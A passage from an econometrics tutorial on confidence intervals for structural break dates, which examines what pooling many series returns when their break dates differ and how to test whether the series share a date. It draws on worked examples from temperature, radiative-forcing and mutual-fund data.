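Pooling many series removes this protection. With 25 series that never break, the sum of their F statistics at any one date has a standard deviation of about 7. The sums at the best and worst dates then usually differ by more than 7.35, so the confidence set excludes some dates even though there is no break. Testing for a break before dating it therefore matters more in a panel than in a single series.

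Testing first does not make Bai's interval reliable, because only samples with a large estimated jump pass the test. Suppose the true jump is 0.4 standard deviations in the middle of 100 dates, so the interval should be ± 69 dates. If the search picks the middle date, F exceeds 8.6 only when the estimated jump is at least 0.59, and the reported interval is then at most ± 32 dates. A small break that passes the test will therefore look more precisely dated than it is. The test screens out most series with no break, but the analyst still needs a method whose coverage holds for small jumps.

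### Sets based on the distribution of the estimated date

Casini and Perron attribute the problems with Bai's interval and the Elliott and Müller set to their assumptions about the size of the break. Bai assumes that the jump shrinks slowly as the sample grows, which understates the uncertainty about a small break. Elliott and Müller let the jump shrink so fast that even its existence remains uncertain, which overstates the uncertainty about a large break. Casini and Perron instead combine their fixed calendar span with noise that increases close to the break.

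Under these assumptions, the distribution of the estimated date depends on where the break falls in the record as well as on its size. For a small jump it has three peaks, and it is usually asymmetric unless the break is in the middle. A symmetric margin cannot describe such a distribution, so they build the interval differently:

1. Estimate the break date, the jump and the variances on each side.
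2. Use these estimates to compute the distribution of the estimated date for a record of this span.
3. Add dates to the set in order of their probability, starting with the most likely, until the total reaches 95%.

The confidence set can consist of several separate intervals. In simulations, its coverage was adequate for breaks of every size and position, and it was always shorter than Elliott and Müller's. For large breaks, the method was practically equivalent to Bai's. A related method turns the least-squares criterion into a probability for each date, much as a Bayesian would. According to *Continuous Record Laplace-based Inference about the Break Date in Structural Change Models* (2018), its coverage is even more accurate.

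Simulation results differ on which method gives the shortest interval. Eo and Morley found that the likelihood-ratio set was the shortest for a jump in the mean of a single series. In *Generalized Laplace Inference in Multiple Change-Points Models* (2018), Bai's interval was the shortest for large breaks and had good coverage. Rounding could explain the difference, because the likelihood-ratio set has to include whole dates in every separate stretch, which adds proportionally more length when the set is only a few dates long.

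### The bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the break date by creating artificial samples from the data. In the simplest version, the analyst fits the break, draws residuals at random with replacement, adds them to the fitted means and searches for the break date again. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimated dates form the interval.

If chance has inflated the estimated jump, every artificial sample contains the inflated jump, and the interval will tend to be too short. The bootstrap can also fail for a more basic reason. Seijo and Sen study a jump in an otherwise smooth regression curve when the observations fall at random points, and argue that the standard regression bootstraps do not give valid intervals. They prove that two other versions work, one that draws from a smoothed distribution and one that draws samples smaller than the original.

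### Intervals for very many series

The simple pooled interval, ± 11 divided by the total signal ratio, ignores the noise in the estimated means. This noise matters when the jumps are small and there are many series. For a break in the middle of T dates with independent errors, a rough calculation shows that the interval should be longer by a factor of

1 + 4/(Ts),

where s is the average signal ratio over all the series, including those that do not break. The cut-off for the likelihood-ratio set needs the same factor. With 100 dates, the factor is 1.16 if every series jumps by half a standard deviation, and 2.6 if only one series in ten does. For a thousand series that each jump by a tenth of a standard deviation, it is 5, and the interval is ± 5.5 dates instead of ± 1.1.

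As in the pooled interval, noise inflates the squared gaps from which the analyst estimates s. Wang and Shao (2020) avoid this bias in *Dating the Break in High-Dimensional Data*. They take two dates before the candidate break and two after it, and pair each early date with a late one. In every series, they multiply the change across the first pair by the change across the second. Because the four errors are independent, the noise in this product averages to zero, while the jump contributes its square. They add the products over all series and all choices of dates, weight the total by the candidate's position, and pick the candidate with the largest value.

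Wang and Shao provide two intervals. One is calculated from a formula using estimates of the total squared jump and the error covariances, and the other uses a bootstrap that adapts to the size of the change. Their theory covers panels with many more series than dates. It requires errors that are independent over time and only weakly related across series, which rules out panels in which every pair of series has the same nonzero correlation. A panel with a strong common factor needs one of the methods that remove the factor first.

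### Choosing a method

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of data, assuming that a test has already found a break.

| Data | Method |
|---|---|
| One series, jump of 1.5 standard deviations or more | Any of the methods for one series. Bai's is the simplest |
| One series, smaller jump or fewer than about 100 dates | Likelihood-ratio set |
| One series, doubtful break, errors independent over time | Likelihood-ratio set, with Elliott and Müller's as a check |
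| One series, persistent errors | Likelihood-ratio set with the previous value in the regression |
| About 10 to 25 independent series over many more dates | Pooled Bai interval or likelihood-ratio set |
| More series than dates | Wang and Shao's bootstrap |

These recommendations are for jumps. Eo and Morley's proof of the cut-off excludes trends as explanatory variables, so it does not cover a bend in the level of a series. For bends, the intervals given earlier are the natural choice. For a single break in level or trend, *GLS estimation and confidence sets for the date of a single break* proposes confidence sets that allow for correlated errors and need only one table of critical values.

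The R package strucchange finds one or more break dates in a single series and computes Bai's intervals for them. The Stata command xtbreak handles both single series and panels. It tests for breaks, estimates their number and dates, and then computes an interval for each date (Ditzen, Karavias and Westerlund, 2021, *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data*). The analyst can exclude between 5% and 25% of the dates at each end of the sample.

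For panels, xtbreak removes common factors in the same way as Karavias and colleagues, so it cannot estimate an unknown factor in a panel without explanatory variables. It also assumes that all series break on the same dates and that the panel has many time periods and even more series. A dozen monthly series over five years would have too few series.

Eo and Morley have published their GAUSS code for the likelihood-ratio set on the journal's website. For a jump in a single series, a spreadsheet is enough to compute the set from the sums of squared residuals.

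## What pooling returns when the dates differ

A change can reach some series later than others. Jiang and Kurozumi (2021), in *A new test for common breaks in heterogeneous panel data models*, call the assumption of a shared date restrictive and cite studies of bond and stock markets in which break dates appear to vary a lot. The pooled search returns one date and one interval even when the true dates differ. If the series jump at their breaks, the estimated date tends to be the true date of some of them. If their slopes change instead, it is close to an average of the true dates.

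### Two groups that jump on different dates

Suppose a series of T observations jumps by δ after observation k0, with independent errors. If the analyst splits it at a later date k, the first k observations mix k0 from the old regime with k − k0 from the new one. This adds

δ² × k0(k − k0)/k

to the expected sum of squared residuals. If the split comes too early, the addition is δ² × (T − k0)(k0 − k)/(T − k). Both expressions follow from the expansion that Bai uses to prove his theorem for a common break. The errors contribute the same expected amount, (T − 2)σ², wherever the split falls, so only the additions affect which date fits best on average.

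Now suppose an early group of series jumps after observation k1 and a late group after k2. Let A1 and A2 be the sums of the squared jumps in the two groups. A candidate date k between k1 and k2 is too late for the early group and too early for the late group, so the total addition is

A1 × k1(k − k1)/k + A2 × (T − k2)(k2 − k)/(T − k).

The second derivative of the first term with respect to k is −2A1k1²/k³, and that of the second term is −2A2(T − k2)²/(T − k)³. Both are negative, so between the two dates the expected sum of squares is concave and its lowest point is at one end. Before k1 and after k2, moving further from the two dates worsens the fit for both groups. The date that minimizes the expected sum of squares is therefore k1 or k2.

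The table shows the addition for one series from each group, in units of the error variance. Each series has 100 observations. The early series breaks after observation 40, with a jump of one standard deviation, and the late series breaks after observation 60.

| Last observation before the break | Equal jumps | Late series has a squared jump 50% larger |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| 40 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
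| 45 | 15.4 | 20.8 |
| 50 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| 55 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 60 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 70 | 25.7 | 30.0 |

If the two groups are equally strong, the halfway date, 50, is the worst choice between the two breaks. If the late group is stronger, the search should return the late group's date and ignore the early group's.

In general, pooling returns the early date if A1 × k1/k2 is larger than A2 × (T − k2)/(T − k1). When both breaks are near the middle of a long record, the two fractions are close to 1, and pooling returns the date of the group with the larger sum of squared jumps. A break near the edge needs a larger sum to be chosen. With breaks after observations 10 and 50 of 100, the early group's sum must be 2.8 times as large as the late group's. If the analyst divides each series' sum of squares by its error variance, the two sums become total signal ratios.

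The argument concerns expected values, and the arch is shallow enough that a small panel can easily return a date between 40 and 60. If each group has ten series that jump by one standard deviation, noise makes observation 50 fit better than observation 40 in about 13% of samples. With fifty series in each group, this happens in less than 1% of samples, because the height of the arch grows in proportion to the number of series, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. A large panel with equal groups returns a date close to 40 in about half of samples and close to 60 in the other half.

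### What is known about where the estimate lands

Jiang and Kurozumi prove a related result for regressions whose coefficients change. They assume two groups of series with break dates at least a fixed fraction of the record apart, errors that are independent across series, and a record that grows faster than the number of series. In large samples, the pooled date lies between the two true dates or within a bounded number of observations of them.

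The proof rules out only estimates outside the two dates, so the proposition allows an estimate anywhere between them. For jumps in the mean, the arch implies that the estimate must be near one of the two dates in large panels.

Whichever group's date the search returns, the other group's estimates are biased. If the split in the example falls at observation 40, the late group's second regime contains 20 observations from the old mean and 40 from the new one, so its estimated jump is only two thirds of the true jump. An analyst could easily mistake the delay for a smaller response.

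### When the pooled date is roughly the mean date

Bai remarks that the pooled estimate can be regarded as the mean of scattered dates. The remark comes from a comparison with an earlier model by Joseph and Wolfson, in which each series draws its break date independently from the same distribution. For jumps, the remark is right only for some patterns of dates.

If the record is long compared with the gaps between the break dates, splitting a series m observations away from its own date adds about mδ² to the sum of squares, where δ is the size of its jump. The total added by a common split is then the sum, over all series, of the squared jump times the distance from the split to that series' date. The median of the series' dates, weighted by their squared jumps, minimises this total.

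Suppose five series with equal jumps break after months 100, 101, 102, 110 and 117 of a 200-month record. The mean date is month 106 and the median is month 102. The expected sum of squares is lowest at month 102, even when the means before and after the break are estimated from the data. Moving the last break from month 117 to month 150 would raise the mean date by almost seven months but barely change the pooled date.

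The median equals the mean if the dates scatter symmetrically, so Bai's remark is roughly right when three conditions hold:

- The dates form a single cluster with similar tails on both sides.
- The size of a series' jump is unrelated to how early it breaks.
- The cluster is not close to either end of the record.

The second condition is easily violated. If the countries most exposed to an oil shock react first and most strongly, the pooled date will be earlier than the mean date. The first condition fails if the break dates form two separate clusters, and the estimate lands near one of them. Similarly, a search for a single break finds only one date in a panel with several common breaks.

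### Bends that are close together average out

The penalty for misplacing a bend grows with the square of the distance, which changes the result. Suppose the errors do not accumulate, and series i alone would date its bend with standard error SEᵢ. Placing the bend at date τ when the true date is τᵢ raises that series' sum of squares, divided by its error variance, by about

(τ − τᵢ)²/SEᵢ².

Each series therefore contributes a parabola, and the sum of these parabolas is another parabola. Its minimum is the average of the true dates, each weighted by the precision of its estimate, 1/SEᵢ².

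If two series bend five months apart and their estimated dates have standard errors of one and two months, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The pooled estimate is then centred one month from the date of the more precisely dated series and four months from the other. If the series had jumped instead, with unequal signal ratios, the pooled date would be near that of the stronger one.

The parabolas are accurate only when the gap between the dates is small compared with the record. For two equally strong groups whose dates are symmetric around the middle of the record, the midpoint remains the best date on average for gaps of up to about a third of the record. If the gap is half the record, the best date is close to the date of one of the two groups. For example, with bends at months 30 and 90 of a 120-month record, the best date is about month 35 or month 85.

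Pooling does not average the break dates in this way when the series have random-walk errors. The analyst has to date the bends in these series as jumps in the growth rate, so the arch applies and the search tends to choose one group's date.

### Two bends five months apart

Suppose two independent series bend at months 30 and 35, and the date estimated from each series alone has a standard error of two months. If an analyst assumes a common date and pools the series, the standard error falls to 2/√2, or 1.41 months, and the 95% interval is the estimate ± 2.8 months.

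The estimate is centred on month 32.5, 2.5 months from each true date. The interval contains month 30 only if the estimate is below about month 32.8, which is 0.19 standard errors above its centre. A normal variable falls below that point 58% of the time, so the coverage is about 58% for month 30 and, by symmetry, for month 35.

The interval contains at least one of the two dates in almost every sample, and it contains their midpoint in 95% of samples. But it contains both dates in only about 15% of samples. As an interval for either series alone, it misses that series' date more than 40% of the time.

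The width of the reported interval does not show whether the series break at different dates, because the interval formulas for bends and jumps do not account for such differences.

The disagreement raises the residuals slightly, because the shared bend fits each series a little worse than its own bend would. In the example, it adds about 3.1 times the error variance to the total sum of squares. If each series has 120 months, the estimated error variance rises by 1.3% and the pooled interval widens by 0.02 months. Estimating the series separately doesn't reveal the disagreement much better, since their intervals are ± 3.9 months and usually overlap. The simplest test for a shared date, which compares the two estimated dates, would detect the gap in only about 42% of samples.

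Adding series makes the pooled interval less likely to cover either true date. Suppose half of the series bend at one date and half at another, and each series alone gives its date with a standard error of two months. As series are added, the pooled estimate stays centred halfway between the two dates while its interval narrows.

| Number of series | Pooled 95% interval, in months | Coverage of each true date, 5 months apart | Coverage of each true date, 1 month apart |
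|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 2.8 | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | ± 2.0 | 29% | 92% |
| 10 | ± 1.2 | 2% | 88% |
| 20 | ± 0.9 | under 0.1% | 80% |
| 50 | ± 0.6 | under 0.1% | 58% |

The pooled interval's coverage depends on the gap between the dates relative to the pooled standard error, so a gap that barely affects coverage in a small panel can greatly reduce it in a large one. For example, coverage is the same for fifty series whose bends are one month apart as for two series whose bends are five months apart. With two equal groups, coverage of each date stays above 90% only if the gap is less than about 1.3 pooled standard errors, which is 1.8 months for two series and 0.6 months for twenty.

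The interval can also be too narrow when the analyst wants only the mean date. Suppose the bend dates come from a distribution with a standard deviation of two months, and the standard error for each series is again two months. The pooled estimate then varies around the mean of that distribution with a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²)/√N, while the formula gives 2/√N. The 95% interval contains the mean date in only 83% of samples, whatever the number of series. Bai's remark is right about the centre of the estimate, but the usual interval leaves out the scatter of the dates.

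### A slow transition

A new technology may take a year to spread, so the mean of every series moves gradually from one level to another. There is then no single break date, but the least-squares search still returns one.

Suppose the mean of each series rises steadily by a total of δ over L months. The search compares two constant means, so the best split on average is at the midpoint of the transition, where the mean is halfway between its old and new levels. As an estimate of when the change began, this date is L/2 months too late, or six months for a one-year transition.

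The date is also less precise than its interval implies. Observations near the midpoint are about equally far from both levels, so it matters little which regime the search assigns them to. Moving the date m months from the midpoint adds only Nδ²m²/L to the sum of squares of N series, compared with Nδ²m for a sudden jump.

Suppose 25 independent series each rise gradually by one standard deviation over 12 months. In about 14% of samples, a break date three months after the midpoint of the rise fits better than the midpoint itself. With a sudden jump, a date three months late would practically never fit better than the true one. The pooled formula still gives an interval of ± 0.4 months for the gradual rise, which Bai's rounding would widen to ± 1 month.

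Adding series reduces the error only slowly. In the example, quadrupling the number of series reduces the typical error by a factor of about 1.6, the cube root of four, whereas for a sudden jump the factor would be four. Song, Banerjee and Kosorok (2014), in *Asymptotics for change-point models under varying degrees of mis-specification*, describe the same slowdown for a jump model fitted to a smooth curve, where the error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size instead of in proportion to it. They also study curves that become steeper as the sample grows, and find that how the estimate behaves depends on how quickly the curve approaches a true jump. A transition that is short compared with the pooled interval does little harm. If the total signal ratio is 1 and the interval is ± 11 months, it hardly matters whether the change took one month or three.

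If N series jump suddenly on dates spread evenly over L months, the penalty near the middle is again Nδ²m²/L, as with a slow transition. So the pooled sum of squares is almost the same whether every series changed gradually over a year or each jumped in a different month. An analyst has to look at the individual series to tell the two apart, and even that may not be enough if the jumps are small.

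A slow change in slope causes fewer problems. If the slope changes steadily over 12 months, the old and new trend lines cross at the midpoint of the transition, and observations far from the midpoint still locate it well. If the transition is short compared with the record, the usual interval for a bend is still roughly right for the midpoint, but it gives little information about when the change began. In the monthly example with 60 months on each side, the interval is ± 1.4 months, while the change began six months before the midpoint.

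### A series that never breaks

A series with no break has a squared jump or squared change in slope of zero, so it has no weight in the median or the average and only adds noise.

For jumps, this noise can be serious in short records or when many series do not break, as in the earlier calculations. For bends it is usually small. Suppose a series has 60 months on each side of its bend, and the estimated date has a standard error of two months. Adding a series of the same length with a straight trend and independent errors typically moves the estimate by about 0.1 months. Adding a hundred such series moves it by about 1.2 months and raises the true standard error to 2.3 months. But the formula treats their chance changes in slope as real, so the reported standard error falls to 1.7 months and the coverage of the confidence interval drops to roughly 86%.

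If none of the series has a break, the estimated date is meaningless. *MSR-CP* (2026), a method for dating bends in rainfall trends in West Bengal, assumes that the slope changes. In its simulations, the estimated date does not converge when the change in slope is zero.

Even if the pooled date is accurate, it does not apply to series that never broke. Bai proposes running a Chow test on each series, splitting it at the pooled date. In a large panel, one series has almost no influence on that date, so the ordinary critical values apply. A cautious analyst can estimate the date from the other N − 1 series and test the one left out.

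This check identifies series with no break, but it does not show whether the others broke on the pooled date. In the example with breaks after observations 40 and 60, suppose the search returns observation 40. A late series that jumps by one standard deviation still has clearly different means before and after observation 40, so a 5% Chow test there would find a break in about 90% of such series, although their break came 20 observations later.

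## Testing for a shared date, and estimating without one

The analyst has to check separately whether the series share a break date, because neither the pooled date nor its interval shows this. The first step is to test each series for a break on its own, since a series without one has no date to compare.

### Comparing the separate dates

Suppose six series each bend once, and the estimated dates are months 28, 30, 31, 33, 34 and 36, each with a standard error of two months. The 95% intervals are the estimates ± 3.9 months, and the only two that do not overlap are those for months 28 and 36.

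Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of a shared date. Two of these intervals fail to overlap only if the estimates are more than 7.8 months apart, which happens in 16% of samples when the true dates are five months apart. A better test compares the gap between the estimates with its own standard error, √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 months. A gap of 5.5 months is then significant at the 5% level, and the test detects the five-month difference in 42% of samples.

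For more than two series, the analyst averages the dates with weights of 1/SEᵢ², where SEᵢ is the standard error for series i, and computes

Q = the sum of (date of series i − weighted average)²/SEᵢ².

If the series share a date and their errors are unrelated, Q follows a chi-square distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, the average break date is month 32, the squared deviations from it add up to 42, and Q is 42/4 = 10.5. The 5% cut-off for five degrees of freedom is 11.1, so the test narrowly fails to reject a shared date (p = 0.06).

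The table gives the share of samples in which Q is significant at the 5% level when half the series bend on one date, half bend on another, and each estimated date has a standard error of two months.

| Number of series | Dates 5 months apart | Dates 1 month apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 6% |
| 4 | 54% | 7% |
| 10 | 80% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 8% |
| 50 | over 99% | 9% |

The last entry shows a problem with large panels. With fifty series and dates one month apart, the pooled interval often misses a given series' date, yet the test detects the difference in only 9% of samples. Q tests for any kind of disagreement among the fifty dates, so it is poor at detecting one particular kind. If the analyst knows beforehand which series belong together, such as oil exporters and oil importers, comparing the two groups' averages detects the one-month gap in 42% of samples.

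Correlated errors also distort Q. If two slopes change in the same direction, a shared shock moves both estimated dates the same way, and the gap between them varies less than Q assumes. For two series with an error correlation of 0.5, Q detects the five-month difference in 39% of samples, compared with 71% for a test that uses the correlation. If one slope rises and the other falls, the shock moves the estimated dates in opposite directions, and Q wrongly rejects a shared date in 11% of samples instead of 5%.

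### Testing whether jumps share a date

Q does not suit jumps, or bends in series with random-walk errors, because their estimated dates are not normally distributed. A likelihood-ratio test works better for these. At every candidate date, the analyst adds up the likelihood ratios of all the series, each calculated as in Eo and Morley's confidence set. The smallest total measures how much worse the model fits the data when all the series must share one break date.

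Of the two toy series used earlier, the first fits best with a break after observation 6 and the second with a break after observation 4.

| Last observation before the break | First series | Second series | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The test statistic is 5.1. For two independent series that share a date, the total at the true date exceeds 12.0 in 5% of large samples. The smallest total cannot be larger than the total at the true date, so 12.0 is a safe cut-off, and the test does not reject a shared date for the toy series. The exact cut-off is lower and depends on how precisely each break can be dated. If one break can be dated almost exactly, the cut-off is 7.35, the same as for a single series.

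Oka and Perron (2017) developed the general version of this test in *Testing for Common Breaks in a Multiple Equations System*. They fit all the equations together, allowing for correlation between their errors, once with shared break dates and once with separate ones. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. The test allows for several breaks per equation and for regressions that include trends or variables that follow random walks.

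The analyst can also use the test within a single equation, for example to check whether a series' mean and volatility changed at the same time. Earlier theory covered only breaks that coincide or lie a fixed fraction of the record apart, which leaves out breaks a few months apart. Oka and Perron's theory allows the separate dates to be arbitrarily close.

The critical values depend on the break sizes and the error variances, so the analyst has to simulate them for each application. This takes a lot of computing because each simulated sample needs its own search, and two series of 100 dates have about 10,000 pairs of candidate break dates, compared with about 100 candidate shared dates. Oka and Perron offer a faster procedure that moves a set of trial dates towards the best fit instead of checking every combination. They designed the test for a small number of equations, and it does not cover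 joined trends.

### A test for joined trends

Kim and colleagues fill that gap with a likelihood-ratio test. In long records, the estimated date of a bend is normally distributed, so the test statistic has an ordinary chi-square distribution if the errors are independent over time.

They also derive a Wald test. Like Q, it compares the estimated dates directly, but it allows for correlation over time and across series. The analyst can date each series separately and then use the estimated error covariances to work out how the estimated dates vary together. For two series with 100 possible break dates each, this takes about 200 fits instead of 10,000.

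Persistent errors cause both tests to reject too often. Kim and colleagues simulated two unrelated series of 100 dates, each with a trend whose slope changes in the middle by half a long-run standard deviation per date. The table gives the share of samples in which each test wrongly rejected the shared date at the 5% level. Persistence is the fraction of each error that carries over to the next date.

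| Persistence | Likelihood ratio, chi-square cut-off | Wald with separate dates, chi-square cut-off | Likelihood ratio, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 15% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 20% | 7% |

The bootstrap in the last column works as follows:

1. Fit the trends with a shared bend date and compute the residuals.
2. Fit a vector autoregression with one lag to the residuals, and correct its coefficients for their known bias.
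3. Use it to generate artificial errors, and add them to the fitted trends.
4. Compute the test statistic on each artificial sample. The p-value is the share of samples with a larger statistic than the real data.

The bootstrap test also had high power. When Kim and colleagues tested the false hypothesis that the dates were five observations apart, the test rejected it in at least 94% of samples. But a gap that large was easy to detect in their design. By the bend formula, each date has a standard error of 0.8 observations, so a gap of five is more than four times the standard error of the difference. With a gap of 2.2 observations, the power would be only about 50%.

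### Temperature and radiative forcing

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether the trends in global temperature and radiative forcing changed slope at the same time. Two series that both trend upwards will be correlated even if they are unrelated, but they are less likely to change slope together by chance, so a shared date would strengthen the case that forcing drives temperature.

The study paired eleven annual temperature series with two measures of forcing, one for long-lived greenhouse gases and one for the total. It examined 1900–1992 and 1963–2014 separately to keep the number of breaks small. It ran every test twice, once on the original temperatures and once after removing the effect of two slow natural cycles in the Atlantic region.

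The table shows four of the comparisons with greenhouse gases for 1900–1992. Each row uses a different version of global temperature, and both p-values come from the bootstrap.

| Global temperature series | Bend in temperature | Bend in greenhouse-gas forcing | Wald p-value | Likelihood-ratio p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT4, original | 1985 | 1963 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Berkeley Earth, original | 1941 | 1963 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
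| HadCRUT4, cycles removed | 1964 | 1963 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| NASA, cycles removed | 1957 | 1963 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

In the first two rows, the estimated dates are 22 years apart, and neither test rejects a shared date at the 5% level. Temperature is so noisy that its own break date is almost unknown. Imposing a shared date on the HadCRUT4 pair gives 1962, almost the same date as greenhouse gases alone give, because the gas series has very little noise and dominates the estimate.

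Removing the cycles makes temperature less noisy, so a smaller gap between break dates can be significant. For the NASA series, where the gap is only six years, the Wald test rejects a shared date but the likelihood-ratio test does not.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the bends are shared. In all 88 pairwise comparisons, the likelihood-ratio test gave a bootstrap p-value of at least 0.06. The estimated dates are better evidence. For 1900–1992, removing the cycles narrowed the range of estimated temperature dates from 1905–1985 to 1954–1966, close to the forcing dates of 1963 and 1966. For 1963–2014, most of the adjusted series bent between 1990 and 1992, as forcing did.

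But some results are evidence against a shared date. Testing the global, northern and southern temperatures together against a forcing series for 1900–1992 gave a bootstrap p-value below 0.01 for two of the three sets of adjusted data. A reasonable reading is that the bends fell within about a decade of each other, but that the data cannot establish that they fell in the same year.

### A test for large panels

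Jiang and Kurozumi designed their test for panels with many series and even more dates. It starts from the pooled date and looks for signs that this date is wrong for some of the series:

1. Estimate one date for the whole panel and fit each series separately before and after it.
2. Add up the residuals of all the series, date by date, to get a running total.
3. Find where the square of this total is largest relative to a measure of the noise, which comes from splitting the record more finely.

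If the date is right for every series, the running total stays close to zero. If some series broke at another time, their residuals have the same sign for a long stretch and the total drifts away from zero. Different break dates also inflate estimates of the long-run variance, so using such an estimate to measure the noise can hide the difference the test is meant to find.

They simulated 50 series of 50 observations each, with moderately persistent errors. Half the series broke after observation 10 and the other half broke later. The table gives the share of samples in which the test rejected a shared break date at the 10% level.

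| Break in the second group, after observation | Dates apart | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 12% |
| 15 | 5 | 32.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 80% |
| 25 | 15 | 94% |
| 40 | 30 | 86% |

With panels of the same size and a shared break date in the middle, the test rejected in 15% of samples, so it cannot detect a gap of two dates. The test is also weak when one group is small. With breaks after observations 15 and 35, it rejected in 98% of samples when the groups were equal in size, 55% when the smaller group had ten series, 26% when it had five and 17% when it had two.

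The number of series also affects the test. With ten series of 20 dates and independent errors, it rejected a shared break date in 14.9% of samples when half the series broke a quarter of the way through the record and half broke three quarters of the way through. It rejected in 14.5% when the date was shared.

These figures may overstate how well the test performs, because every simulated coefficient change was an increase. The running total adds the residuals of all the series, so increases and decreases within a group would partly cancel. The test also assumes that errors are unrelated across series.

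The test can reject a single shared date even when all the series break together, if they share more than one break. When all the series shared two breaks, it rejected in 96% of samples with 50 series of 50 dates and independent errors. Jiang and Kurozumi met this problem in monthly returns on US mutual funds for 2005–2011, where the test rejected a single shared break in nine of ten fund categories. Separate searches on several funds found breaks in early 2006, early 2008 and early 2009, which suggests several shared breaks.

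They then tested June 2008 to December 2011 alone. The test did not reject a shared break at the 5% level in any category, and the estimated date was December 2008 in all of them. They take this as evidence of one common break during the financial crisis. The evidence is more convincing for the category with 205 funds than for the one with seven, because in their simulations with ten series of 50 dates, the test rejected a shared break in only 28% to 39% of samples, even when the breaks were half the record apart.

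### What a failure to reject is worth

Failing to reject the hypothesis of a common break date does not show that the dates are the same. A confidence interval for the gap between the dates is more informative than a p-value. If two series have estimated dates one month apart, each with a standard error of two months, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −4.5 to 6.5 months. The series may share a date, or one may have had its break half a year after the other.

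The data alone cannot show that break dates are close enough to pool. For two equal groups of bends, the pooled interval is roughly right only if the gap between the groups' dates is below about 1.3 pooled standard errors. The interval for that gap, estimated from the two group averages, is ± 3.9 pooled standard errors, a margin three times that limit. Adding series shrinks the limit and the margin at the same rate, so no number of series is enough. The case for a shared date therefore has to rest partly on outside knowledge, such as a law that took effect everywhere on one day.

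Many analysts test for a shared date and pool the series if the test does not reject. For the two series that bend five months apart, this procedure pools in 58% of samples. Across all samples, pooled or not, the reported interval contains a given series' true date about 73% of the time. That is better than the 58% from always pooling, but below the 95% the analyst assumes.

### Groups with their own dates

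If some series break together and others later, the analyst can estimate one date per group. Jiang and Kurozumi cite two methods of this kind, one by Okui and Wang and the other by Lumsdaine, Okui and Wang. Both estimate the break dates, coefficients and group membership at the same time, with the same coefficients for every series in a group. The second also lets series change groups at the break.

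A simple version for jumps, in which each series keeps its own means, shows how such methods work:

1. Choose a number of groups and assign each series to one of them.
2. Run the pooled search within each group.
3. Move each series to the group whose date gives it the smallest sum of squared residuals.
4. Repeat the last two steps until no series moves.

The published methods find the right dates and groups in large panels if the analyst knows the number of groups and starts from suitable initial values.

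A series is easier to assign to the right group when the groups' break dates are farther apart. Suppose the two dates are known and the series jumps by one standard deviation. If the dates are 20 observations apart, the wrong date fits better in about 1% of samples. If they are five apart, it fits better in 13%, or in 29% if the jump is half as large.

Sorting series by their estimated dates can also suggest groups that do not exist. Suppose fifty series bend on the same date, and each estimated date has a standard error of two months. The averages of the 25 earliest and the 25 latest estimates will be about 3.2 months apart. The usual formula gives this gap a standard error of less than 0.6 months, so it looks highly significant. It is safer to group the series by something other than their dates, such as industry or country.

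### A central date and a spread

If the dates differ without forming groups, the analyst can treat them as draws from one distribution, as Joseph and Wolfson do, and estimate its centre and spread. Partial pooling also uses the distribution to improve the estimated date for each series.

For bends, the calculation is the one medical researchers use to combine clinical trials that may have different true effects. In the example with six series, the estimated dates have a variance of 42/5 = 8.4. Estimation error accounts for 2² = 4 of this, which leaves 4.4 for true differences between the dates, a standard deviation of 2.1 months. (If the remainder is negative, the analyst sets it to zero, which gives the ordinary pooled estimate.)

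| Quantity | Estimate, in months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shared date, assuming there is one | 32 | ± 1.6 |
| Central date, if the dates differ | 32 | ± 2.3 |
| Date of the latest series, from its own data | 36 | ± 3.9 |
| Date of the latest series, partially pooled | 34.1 | ± 3.0 |
| Date of a similar series outside the panel | 32 | ± 4.7 |

Partial pooling moves each series' estimated break date towards the centre, here month 32. True differences account for 4.4/8.4, or 52%, of the variance, so each estimate keeps 52% of its distance from month 32. An estimate with a larger standard error would move further.

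The test gave a p-value of 0.06, so an analyst who pooled on that basis would report ± 1.6. Partial pooling gives a wider interval and avoids a yes-or-no decision about whether the dates are shared.

Six series are too few to estimate the spread precisely, however. A 95% interval for the standard deviation of the true dates runs from zero to almost seven months, and allowing for this uncertainty widens the interval for the central date to about ± 3.0. An analyst who reports the central date should therefore also report the spread and its uncertainty. If the dates form two clusters, the central date may fall in a month when none of the series broke.

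For jumps, the analyst can estimate the probability of each break date directly, starting with equal probabilities for all dates. For each series, the analyst multiplies the probability of each date by the likelihood of that series' data given a break at that date, then rescales the results to add up to one. The analyst averages the rescaled probabilities across series and repeats these steps with the averages until they barely change.

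In the second toy series, the data are about 13 times as likely under a break after observation 4 as under a break after observation 6. The method would still favour observation 6 for this series if the rest of the panel made that date more than 13 times as probable as observation 4. Estimating the distribution of break dates across series requires a panel of dozens, so two series are far too few.

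### Which series broke

After pooling, the analyst can run a Chow test on each series, at the date estimated from the others, to see which series changed there. Some tests will miss real changes, and others will flag series that didn't change. Suppose 50 of 100 series jump by half a standard deviation in the middle of 100 dates. Chow tests at the 5% level find about 35 of the 50 and wrongly flag two or three of the others. Tests at the 0.05% level are unlikely to flag any series wrongly, but they find only about eight of the 50.

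A related series can make it easier to tell whether a noisy series broke at all. Tests on temperature alone gave mixed evidence of a slowdown in warming after the early 1990s. Kim and colleagues tested temperature together with a forcing series that clearly slowed down, using the correlation between the errors in the two series. With the natural cycles removed, they rejected a constant trend at the 10% level for seven of the eleven temperature series when they used greenhouse gases, and for eight when they used total forcing. They could not reject it for any of the three northern-hemisphere series in either case.

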